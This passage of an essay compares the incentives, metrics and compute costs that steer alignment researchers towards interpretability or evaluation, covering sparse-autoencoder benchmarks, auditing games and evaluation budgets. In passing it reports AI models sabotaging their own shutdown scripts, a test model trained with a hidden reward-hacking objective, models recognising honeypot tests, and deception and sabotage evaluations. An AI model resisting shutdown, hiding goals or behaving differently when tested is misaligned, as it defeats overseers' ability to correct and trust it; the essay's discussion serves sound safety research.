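Researchers cannot randomly assign leaders to fields, but a leader's death can serve as a natural experiment. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. It compared the small subfields in which they had worked with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. These deaths were unrelated to the merit of the scientists' approaches, so they provide accidental variation in leadership that alignment research lacks.

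After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published much less in the subfield. The number of papers by people who had never collaborated with the star rose by about 8%. These papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership while the star was alive.

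This is good evidence that one person's presence can influence who works on a topic and with which ideas. It does not establish Hendrycks's claim that a star can draw too many people into a field, because the 8% are people whom a star had kept out. If interpretability followed the same pattern, Olah's associates would fill the field and people with rival approaches would avoid it. There was some of that before 2023, when the two communities hardly met, but many researchers from the older one have since moved towards the mechanistic label. A leading figure should also be easier to ignore in interpretability, because a newcomer can start alone with a small open-weight model, while life scientists depend on large laboratories and long grants.

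George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied what happens when a topic suddenly becomes crowded. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, over 300 of them to the United States. Soviet mathematics had developed largely apart from American mathematics and had its own strengths, such as differential equations, so the newcomers crowded some American specialities and hardly affected others. In *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians moved away from the specialities that received many émigrés. In an earlier paper, they found that Americans whose work overlapped with that of the Soviets became less productive.

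So training does not fix a researcher's topic for life, even in a subject as specialised as mathematics. Competition led people to change topic here, for reasons unrelated to which branch was more valuable. But most of these moves were between branches of one discipline. Going from algebra to geometry is more like going from SAEs to probes than like going from SAEs to tests of whether a model can help make a bioweapon. Larger moves are harder, and funders have found it expensive to get scientists to change topic.

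The Americans were also competing for a fairly fixed number of jobs and journal pages, whereas alignment research has been growing. MATS had 20 mentors and 63 fellows in its Winter 2024 cohort, and 100 mentors and 120 fellows in summer 2026. While the number of places is growing, a crowded field can attract people because it offers mentors and colleagues, and the language researchers who took up the word "mechanistic" were moving towards a crowded field. But newcomers already face considerable competition, with about 2,200 applicants for 120 places. If competition starts to push people out of interpretability, those whose skills are also useful in evaluation will probably leave first, leaving the field more mathematical.

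## Publishable results and results that outsiders can judge

A newcomer who wins one of these places soon has to show results. Universities and labs that might hire her look at her papers, so she needs projects that reviewers will recognise as contributions. If she also wants her work to make AI safer, she may have to convince people who never read papers, such as the executives who decide whether to release a model and the officials who regulate it. Legibility, meaning how easily an audience can understand and judge a result, can differ greatly between these groups. A reviewer can tell from a graph that one SAE beats another, but a minister can't. A minister will immediately understand that a model disabled its own shutdown script, though a reviewer may ask what is new about the experiment.

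### What makes a paper

An interpretability paper usually presents a new method, a better score on an accepted metric, or an explanation of a circuit, as in Nanda's work on modular addition. An evaluation paper usually presents a benchmark with a ranking of models, or a striking demonstration of misbehaviour.

Better scores can come quickly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on one GPU, so a student with the same hardware could compare two dozen variants in under two weeks. Explaining a circuit takes longer. In the field's early years, such explanations were also hard to publish, because much of the argument was qualitative and reviewers had no benchmark to compare it with. This is probably part of why early interpretability researchers posted so much on forums, and it gave supervisors who cared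 about a student's career some reason to advise against the work.

Evaluation can be slow too. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) estimates that the model with the hidden reward-hacking objective, which four teams audited, took 8 to 12 person-months to make. About 30% of that time probably went into building and testing the training method, and Marks guesses that a similar model would now take 1.5 to 3 person-months. But once a good test exists, its owners can get another result from every new model or tool with little extra work.

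The pressure to publish doesn't clearly favour either programme, but within each it favours work that produces a number. Marks, who works at Anthropic, thinks alignment suffers from having too few good numbers. People who design network architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so they can tell when they have succeeded. By Marks's account, an alignment researcher gets one bit of feedback per project, which is how well people receive the paper. If people like a paper because it is elegant or fashionable, the researcher learns to write elegant or fashionable papers. A metric would prevent this if it measured the right thing.

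### Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders

SAE researchers had a metric. An SAE turns a vector of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, and then rebuilds x by adding up the directions of the few active features, each scaled by its strength. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features. A larger λ gives a sparser SAE, with fewer active features, but a less accurate one. Researchers often report accuracy as explained variance:

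explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of the SAE) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means the SAE does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it reconstructs perfectly. At 0.71, the SAE leaves 29% of the variation unexplained. Comparisons between SAEs are fair only at equal sparsity, since an SAE can reconstruct better just by using more features.

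The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was an excellent target for a paper. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so an SAE's features can't be checked against them, but a computer can calculate reconstruction error without any human judgement. A researcher could change the penalty or the activation function, plot error against sparsity, and show reviewers that the new curve beat the previous best. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of broader tests, describes this trade-off as the field's main focus up to then. The trade-off was also a plausible measure of quality, because one would expect an SAE limited to a few features at a time to reconstruct the activations badly if those features were wrong.

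Korznikov and colleagues tested this argument on artificial data. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three found only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. When every feature was equally common, one popular design explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9% of them. So good reconstruction did not guarantee the right features, though TopK's success suggests that the failure was not inherent in SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also assumed superposition, which Cammarata's essay disputes.

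By then, other researchers had tried SAEs on practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes trained on raw activations, using 113 classification datasets. One task was to tell whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. Because SAE features should correspond to real concepts, the team expected them to help where ordinary probes struggle, such as when examples are few or some labels are wrong.

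To avoid choosing methods after seeing the test results, they imagined an engineer who picks whichever of several methods does best on validation data, then uses it on fresh test data. They measured whether she would do better if SAE probes were among her options. With plentiful, balanced data, she would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average. Adding SAE probes did not help with scarce or unbalanced data either. Validation data would mislead her if labels were wrong or the kind of text changed, so for those cases the team compared the two kinds of probe directly. SAE probes again had no advantage.

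Kantamneni and Engels wanted SAEs to win, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they describe how often they nearly concluded that SAE probes were better. When they let SAE probes use every word of a text, the share of datasets on which these probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, and the share fell to 8.7%. They also found that newer SAE designs, which reconstructed activations better, were not significantly better for probing.

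Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a safety problem. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tried them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

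One of their measurements shows that a small reconstruction error can mislead, because the information an SAE loses can matter much more on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. When they trained the linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the raw activations, its score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on unfamiliar ones.

The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, although it acknowledged that SAEs had some use. For example, they had helped the researchers notice that only the harmless prompts in an early dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks. But Smith and colleagues no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, suspected that the field had over-invested in them, and advised others to spend much less effort on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The team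 later said that it would have progressed much faster in 2024 if it had measured success on practical tasks. It had never known how a lower but non-zero reconstruction error affected what an SAE could do.

These tests may be unfair to SAEs. A reader of the *Takeaways* post pointed out that even an ideal SAE could do worse than an ordinary probe, because a complicated concept may consist of more features than the SAE probe is allowed to use, or the model may not represent it at the layer under study. An ordinary probe can combine many weak clues. Smith and colleagues also became less sure that a perfect SAE should do better. The results are therefore strong evidence against using SAEs to detect something one can already name, but much weaker evidence against using them to find things nobody thought to look for.

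### How much publishing had to do with it

The appeal of reconstruction error fits the definition of a non-evidential influence fairly well, since improvements in it were publishable whether or not SAEs were useful for safety. It is harder to say how much of the work this explains. The metric was easy to compute and had a plausible rationale, so researchers with no interest in publishing might have chosen it too. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier negative results on practical tasks, compared with a large literature on improving SAEs. This could be because researchers had trouble publishing failures or because few had run the tests.

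Conferences did accept criticism of SAEs once it came. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading venues, published Kantamneni and colleagues in 2025 and included *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* in its 2026 programme. Google DeepMind's team thought its results unsuited to a paper and posted them as informal notes. A well-known lab can easily do that, but a student who spends six months on a similar failure might have nothing to put on her CV. It also helped that the developers of SAEs were willing to test them. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who led the work on JumpReLU, a leading SAE design, is an author of both the Kantamneni paper and the DeepMind notes.

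The broader tests that followed may not be good enough either. *SAEBench* found that a design called Matryoshka was far better at separating concepts even though it reconstructed slightly less well, an advantage the old metric would have hidden. But Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real models while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on several standard measures, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing what a model knows.

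The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because in one version each feature's direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start. In a space of thousands of dimensions, it could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours. Still, if a partly random SAE nearly ties with a trained one on a measure, that measure cannot show that the trained one found the model's real concepts. In May 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited six of the SAEBench measures, motivated by the same concern that an unreliable measure leads researchers to pursue changes that only look like progress.

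All this affected what people did within interpretability more than whether they chose it over evaluation. A steady supply of small projects that newcomers could finish and publish may well have drawn some people into the field, but nobody has measured how many.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

Researchers can likewise publish an evaluation that doesn't measure what its title says it measures. Such an evaluation lacks what psychologists call construct validity, which a test of honesty has if its score really depends on honesty. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring faults in how benchmark designers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers, and only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. The review covered benchmarks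 of all kinds, so that share could be higher or lower among alignment benchmarks.

The honeypots for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this fault, since the score depended partly on the model's ability to recognise tests. A lie detector could fail in a similar way if it learned to react to phrases like "I should lie now". It would score well on a benchmark full of such phrases but miss a model that lies without using them.

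Auditing games have better validity than most evaluations because the auditors have to find something the designers know is there. Marks therefore proposes that auditing researchers all use the same measure of a new tool: how much it raises an auditing agent's success rate on a standard set of test models. This measure would work for tools from both programmes. It would also have saved SAE researchers some trouble by requiring them to show that an SAE helped someone find something.

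Marks lists reasons why the measure isn't ready. At the time there was only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, so the team had to use it both to tune its agents and to grade them. Heavy training had made that model odd in ways unrelated to its hidden goal. Some of its training documents also more or less stated the goal, so a tool could do well just by finding one. That approach would not help with a model that had picked up a bad goal without any such document.

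Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it has bad aims, raised another problem in a comment on the proposal. He said that simply provoking current models works very well because they are bad at keeping secrets, but he does not expect it to work on the models that worry him most. If he is right, benchmarks built from current models overstate the value of black-box tools, and this accounts for part of those tools' lead in AuditBench.

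Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objects to the whole idea. He thinks great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can score in advance against the old ones, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. He would rather have junior researchers unsure what to work on, since the subject is confusing. Marks agrees about bad metrics but thinks this one could be good. He thinks the best way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem that nobody could solve without it. The SAE episode partly supports both of them. Researchers spent a long time improving a number that meant little, as Ngo would predict, but they discovered this by measuring something else, which supports Marks.

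Independent checks would catch more of these mistakes, but they seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication or an outside audit of its main claim. Four papers reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were on red-teaming or robustness, where attacking the model is the subject. Neither of the two interpretability papers reported such results.

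Navaie coded only ten papers, and did so alone. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent checks runs from 0 to 27.8%, which supports Navaie's conclusion that the practice can't be common, as long as the ten are typical. Applying the same formula to the two interpretability papers gives an upper limit of about 66%, so the pilot can't show which programme checks its work better. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is under way.

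### Evidence that outsiders will act on

Executives and officials have to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to justify an expensive response, such as withdrawing it. Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade them.

Greenblatt imagines that researchers have trained a device to read a model's internal states and report honestly what the model expects to happen. The device reports that an action the model proposes would have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. People examine the action and still can't see what is wrong with it, even with explanations. Greenblatt doubts that they would take drastic steps, even if strong theory and many successful experiments supported the device. He also doubts that they would do so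 because a deception probe fired suspiciously often. He thinks people will want to see the model do something bad that they can understand, and that even this may not be enough.

He allows several exceptions. Interpretability could help researchers find behavioural evidence, for example by leading them to a prompt that makes the model do something outrageous. They would have to show that they had not searched too hard, because with enough effort one can probably make any model look bad. Internal evidence could also help explain behaviour that people have already seen, for example by supporting the view that an act of sabotage was deliberate, though he would not rest the main case on it. It would be more convincing if the malign reasoning that researchers read from the model's internals also predicted what the model did.

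Other uses do not depend on persuading sceptics. Engineers who trust a detector can tighten their own precautions, or use it to test which training methods remove the problem. A company could promise, perhaps in a binding contract, to respond in a certain way if the detector fires. Greenblatt therefore advises interpretability researchers to think about who will use their results and how. He is less keen on detection methods that neither find bad behaviour nor are cheap and robust enough to test training methods repeatedly.

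The argument is a forecast about how people will react, and Redwood Research offers no experiment to support it. One reader replied that the interpretability community could take it as a challenge to explain better what a suspicious probe result means and why it should alarm people. Better explanations would help, but a track record would probably help more. Courts convict people on DNA evidence that few jurors could explain, because the method has a long record in cases that people could check by other means. People could come to trust a deception probe in the same way if it kept flagging models that later misbehaved openly. But real cases of a model hiding a dangerous aim are scarce, and models with planted aims may not convince a sceptic.

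Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 is a good example of Greenblatt's first exception, since most outsiders can understand the misconduct that the steering vector brought back, even though few would understand the vector itself.

### When legibility is a good reason

If a safety result is useful only when somebody acts on it, a researcher should consider how likely that is. One rough method is to multiply the probability that a technique finds a dangerous flaw by the probability that those in charge then act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an internal detector would find 60% of dangerous models but executives would act on its findings only 10% of the time, while a behavioural test would find 30% and executives would act half the time. The detector would lead to action on 6% of dangerous models and the test on 15%, so the test would do more good despite finding fewer of them. If the company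 had promised to act whenever the detector fired, and kept its promise 40% of the time, the detector would lead to action on 24% and be the better choice.

Legibility to decision-makers can therefore be part of what makes a programme better, in which case it belongs with E in the earlier model. Legibility to reviewers belongs mostly with N, because a paper helps its author's career whether or not the work makes anyone safer. The two overlap, because a researcher without papers may not get a job where she can do useful work. She can ask whether she would still prefer the more publishable project if she already had a permanent post.

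A result that is easy to understand can still be false. Palisade's finding that models sabotage their own shutdown is very easy to understand, and a minister who heard about it might well have concluded that the models wanted to survive. A clearer instruction removed the behaviour in Gemini, but that correction is duller and harder to explain. An evaluator who wants to influence policy therefore has an incentive to stop after the striking demonstration, and the public is unlikely to notice that further tests are missing.

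### Legible problems and persuasive memos

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argues that working on legible problems may even do harm. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI, or allow others to, while it remains unsolved. Solving such a problem removes an obstacle to deployment. If leaders don't recognize other serious problems that remain, they will deploy the AI sooner, leaving less time to solve those problems. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative expected value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

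The argument holds only if leaders delay deployment until the problems they understand are solved. One reader doubted this and expected competition to push companies into deploying an AI even if they knew of a 20% chance of catastrophe. In that case, solving a legible problem would make the AI safer without bringing its deployment forward much. Another reader was wary of any argument for holding back a straightforward improvement on the grounds that others will respond badly to it. Dai mentions a reply he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that work on legible problems, such as making current models behave, may build the skills and knowledge that harder problems require. Dai would then ask whether even less legible problems deserve the effort more.

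Dai's distinction does not correspond closely to the division between interpretability and evaluation. An evaluation can reveal a danger nobody had noticed, which is the work he recommends, or help a company fix a well-known fault, which is the work he worries about. Interpretability could likewise reveal hidden aims or help to ship a product. His examples in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* include the concentration of power in an economy run by advanced AI, and the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy. Neither reading activations nor running honeypots is an obvious way to tackle these problems, so someone whom Dai fully persuaded might leave both programmes.

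Ngo has a different complaint about work that aims to convince outsiders. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its new, more practical approach in a post, he commented that most of the safety field seemed to be working towards persuasive memos for politicians and no longer hoped to solve misalignment. He thought the team's approach was more principled than that but might drift the same way. For instance, research on stopping models from behaving differently in tests could help fix the models, or it could end up as a way to get better evidence to show politicians and lab leaders. He wants more work that tries to understand intelligence at a fundamental level.

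Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the SAE notes, replied that many ordinary lines of work could determine whether a catastrophe happens, such as reading models' chains of thought, AI control and the interpretability of reasoning models. In his view, nearly all progress comes from incremental work like this, and he asked Ngo to say openly that his criticism depended on rejecting that view. Ngo accepted that he had put some things badly. He did not think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence, and he distinguished work whose payoff is mainly political from engineering that tries to make models more aligned. But he still regarded interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good, and was unsure whether evaluations helped, did harm or made no difference. Shah thought incremental work could backfire but that, taken together, it substantially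 reduced the risk.

Neither of them offered data, and their disagreement is mostly about how science makes progress. Ngo's charge about memos is strongest against evaluations that produce only alarm. It is weaker when the result would change a decision a company has to make, because persuading the company is then part of preventing the harm.

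## Compute and access to models

Studying a company's model takes hardware, money or the company's permission. An interpretability or evaluation project can cost less than a textbook or more than most research groups could pay, so which programme is cheaper for a particular researcher depends on the project and on what she already has. Interpretability looks more expensive because it needs the model's weights and chips to run them on, while evaluation seems to need only a paid account.

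### Memory and storage

Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and white-box work usually requires the whole model to fit in their memory. At the usual 2 bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model such as Qwen3-32B, which Cammarata audited, takes up 64 GB. That fits on one H100, a common data-centre GPU with 80 GB, and leaves 16 GB for activations. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB, so its weights alone fill 25 H100s.

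Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB and fits on a server with eight H100s. In *Specifications and availability for the H100 (InfiniBand) GPU instance*, the cloud company CoreWeave recommends such a server for compressed versions of Kimi K2.6 and other large open-weight models. But compression rounds off the weights, which slightly changes the activations, so a researcher has to check that her findings also hold in the original model. Training a model takes more memory than running it. Updating every weight of the 32-billion-parameter model by the standard method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 GB, because the GPUs also have to hold several extra numbers for each weight.

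Storage can be a bigger burden than memory. In Qwen3-8B, one of seven models for which *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs, each layer produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). At 2 bytes per number, the activations for a billion tokens take up about 8.2 TB for one layer and 295 TB for all 36. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes, some 13,000 times as much as that single layer, to make Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools.

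Most interpretability projects don't need to store large amounts of activation data. Training a probe on one activation vector from each of 10,000 prompts requires storing 82 MB. Someone training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can use the activations as the model produces them and then discard them.

### What evaluations cost

Evaluators mostly pay by the run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs on tasks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, which cost about $40,000 in total, or about $1.84 each. At that price, testing an AI agent five times on each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $9,200.

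Newer models can cost more or less than that. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, paid an average of $3.76 per task for Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort. At that price, her evaluation would cost $18,800. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported the same overall score from OpenAI's model at about 40% of the cost, which would reduce the total to roughly $7,500. All these tests measure capability, so their costs are only a guide to the cost of an alignment evaluation.

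A honeypot that needs only one reply is far cheaper. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a 3,000-token scenario with a 2,000-token reply costs 13 cents. The table compares some projects from both programmes, using the rental price of $2.50 per H100-hour assumed in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a review of evaluation costs. In PaperBench, one of the benchmarks in that review, an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers.

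| Project | What it uses | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE trained on 1.5 billion tokens | 12 H100-hours | $30 |
| 1,000 single-reply honeypots on Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 million tokens | $130 |
| A whole study of SAE benchmarks | 1,170–2,200 H100-hours | $2,900–5,500 |
| 1,000 agent tasks, five runs each | 5,000 runs at $1.84 | $9,200 |
| One agent on PaperBench | Model use, GPUs and grading | $9,500 |
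| The Holistic Agent Leaderboard with eight runs in place of each one | About 174,000 runs | $320,000 |

The SAE figures come from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, whose experiments each used a single H100. Training the SAEs on language models took about 84 GPU hours, and scoring them took 500 to 650. The project's total was two to three times the sum of these, presumably because of trial runs. So this interpretability project used most of its compute for evaluation, though it was evaluating SAEs rather than a model's behaviour.

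Repetition makes agent evaluations expensive. On one customer-service benchmark that Hugging Face describes, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Safety evaluators often look for much rarer failures. If a model sabotages its task once in 1,000 runs, they need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of seeing no sabotage is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. At $1.84 per run, 3,000 runs cost about $5,500.

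The known ways to save money on evaluations suit capability testing better than alignment testing. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping only tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents passed. This cuts the number of tasks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and still ranks agents in nearly the same order. But it would remove a honeypot that almost every model passes, even if the one model that fails it is the one to worry about. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts how a run will end from how it begins, so it could miss an agent that behaves well until the last step.

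Too small a token budget can also make a model look safer than it is. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied how many tokens agents could use on each task. About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI estimated that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled human about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it could succeed at the same rate on tasks that take about four hours. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

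The price of a run that uses 50 million tokens depends on how many of them the model has already read, because companies charge much less for rereading. A run on Fable 5.1 with 48 million reread tokens, 1 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens costs about $75. Someone who can't afford that may report that the model failed when it only ran out of tokens.

Evaluators also have to keep buying access to new models. In *Video2World*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to watch a video of a physical task and rebuild it as a working robot simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 2.5% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 25.5%. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that agents can hardly do this. By contrast, interpretability findings about a circuit in an old open-weight model stay true of that model, though they may matter less each year, and its weights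 remain available after a company retires a product.

### Academics, independent evaluators and lab staff

The best figures on academic computing come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024), which surveyed 50 AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 41% could not run a job across more than one machine. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. The survey was small and spread through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. It is also old, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still used its figures.

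Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind AuditBench, takes up 140 GB. It fits on four data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each, but not on four desktop GPUs with 24 GB each, which were all that one professor at an American liberal arts college had. Researchers with either setup can train probes and SAEs on smaller models, but they can't easily study how a large model's internal structure forms during training, because they would have to train one themselves or find copies that someone else saved during training. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that training Pythia-6.9B, a small model by current standards, would take 170 days on four A100s, the generation of GPU before the H100.

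University accounting may also push academics towards open-weight models. In the survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing and relied on machines their institution owned. Students use those machines for free, but someone has to pay for tests on Claude or GPT. Renting four H100s for a month would cost $7,200, not much less than the $9,200 agent evaluation, but only the evaluation would appear to the student as a cost. The survey did not cover payments to AI companies, so this is an inference. The incentive also doesn't strictly favour interpretability, because students can run behavioural tests on the same GPUs. But a student who wants to do work that is impossible with a closed model will study the open-weight model's internals.

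Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, suggest that academia may be especially well suited to mechanistic interpretability, because researchers can improve its methods without the largest models and can easily publish the results. This was an aside in a report on companies, but it is consistent with the survey.

Independent evaluators with a budget can test the newest public models on the day of release, but they can't read activations or add steering vectors. Several companies also show outsiders only a summary of the model's chain of thought. Evaluators may also be testing more than one model without intending to. During Artificial Analysis's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's servers passed requests that set off a safety filter to other Claude models, which produced about 4% of the output tokens. An evaluator asking about bioweapons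 would presumably set off the filter much more often. She would learn how safe the product is, which is useful, but not what the underlying model knows.

Some researchers find cheaper ways to use models. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests how agents adapt as world events unfold, used coding subscriptions from the models' developers, at about $220 a month each. It estimates that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. This option lasts only as long as the developers keep selling subscriptions on those terms.

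Staff at frontier labs can do both interpretability and evaluation work on the same model. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed both honeypots and access to activations, so only people with Anthropic's permission could have run it. Lab staff can also study models before release. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, lists internships and joint projects as ways for academics to reach company clusters of up to tens of thousands of GPUs. A student who gets access this way also meets the company's researchers and learns which questions interest them.

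Access therefore favours interpretability for academics who have GPUs but no cash, and evaluation for independent groups that have cash but no access to model weights. It does not clearly favour either for lab staff. There is decent evidence that resources limit academics. Khandelwal and colleagues report that most respondents would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. There is no comparable evidence that these limits move alignment researchers between interpretability and evaluation.

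### Shared tools

Several projects have reduced the compute needed for white-box work. Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which are like SAEs but imitate the computation a layer performs instead of reconstructing its activations. Anyone can download these tools free, so a student doesn't have to train her own, but she is less free to choose the model. The most ambitious tools, transcoders that follow a computation across layers, are available only for the two smallest models, because the compute needed to train them rises steeply with the number of layers.

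*Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs for models of up to 35 billion parameters. By releasing SAEs, Google and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, have made Gemma and Qwen much more convenient to study than other model families. A researcher who picks Gemma because Google has already released SAEs for it may have chosen well, but she would have had the same reason to pick it if Gemma were unrepresentative.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) helps with the memory problem. A researcher writes an experiment on her own computer with NNsight, a free software library, then sends it to NDIF's machines, which already hold the model. Many people share one copy, and an experiment may take less than a second. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for research and teaching, but users outside the United States need an American collaborator. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists models as large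 as Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, both from 2025 or earlier.

NDIF's hardware is also modest for a national service. Its largest server has eight H200s with 141 GB each, or 1,128 GB in all. Llama 405B takes up 810 GB at 2 bytes per parameter and DeepSeek R1 takes up 671 GB at 1 byte, so that server can't hold both at once. Ordinary academic users of the same supercomputer can request one such server per job. According to ACCESS, which allocates time on American academic supercomputers, those users recently waited 4.8 hours on average and up to 74 hours. Software is also a limitation. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes most existing software for reading and steering activations as a poor fit for models too large for one GPU, and offers a replacement.

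American academics can also apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a government-led pool of computing, data and models. It has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. The teams work on subjects as varied as crop pests and cancer treatment, so only a small share of the support can have reached alignment. Better-known universities have also been quicker to use such resources. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used about three quarters of the computing time on national systems from 2014 to 2023.

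Better open-weight models narrow the gap for both programmes. In June 2026 the best of them scored 44 on the overall index of Artificial Analysis (2026), against 56 for the best closed model then available and 60 for one that had been withdrawn. At the rental price above, a server that can run a compressed version of a very large open model costs $20 an hour. An evaluator who uses an open model can repeat her test on the same model next year, which a company's paid interface may not allow.

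AI agents reduce the need for skilled labour, another scarce resource. In PaperBench, an attempt to replicate one paper with OpenAI's o1, now an old model, cost about $400 in model usage and took 12 hours on a cheap GPU. A mathematician who can't build a test environment, or a security engineer who can't write an SAE, can now ask an agent to do much of the work. This should weaken the effect of researchers' training on their choice between programmes. It could strengthen the effect of money, because someone with ten times the budget can run ten times as many agents. Judgement may remain scarce, since the agent in AuditBench often failed to follow up good leads from an SAE.

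### Motion sensors and satellite images

Studies of other fields give causal evidence that cheaper tools change what researchers work on. In November 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a motion-sensing camera for its games console, for about $150. Hobbyists soon got it to work with ordinary computers, which gave scientists an unexpected substitute for expensive equipment. Jeffrey Furman and Florenta Teodoridis, in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (2020), used this as a natural experiment to study computer scientists and electrical engineers. These researchers produced more ideas after the Kinect arrived, and the ideas were more varied and further from their earlier work. The effect was stronger among those who had not published on motion sensing before.

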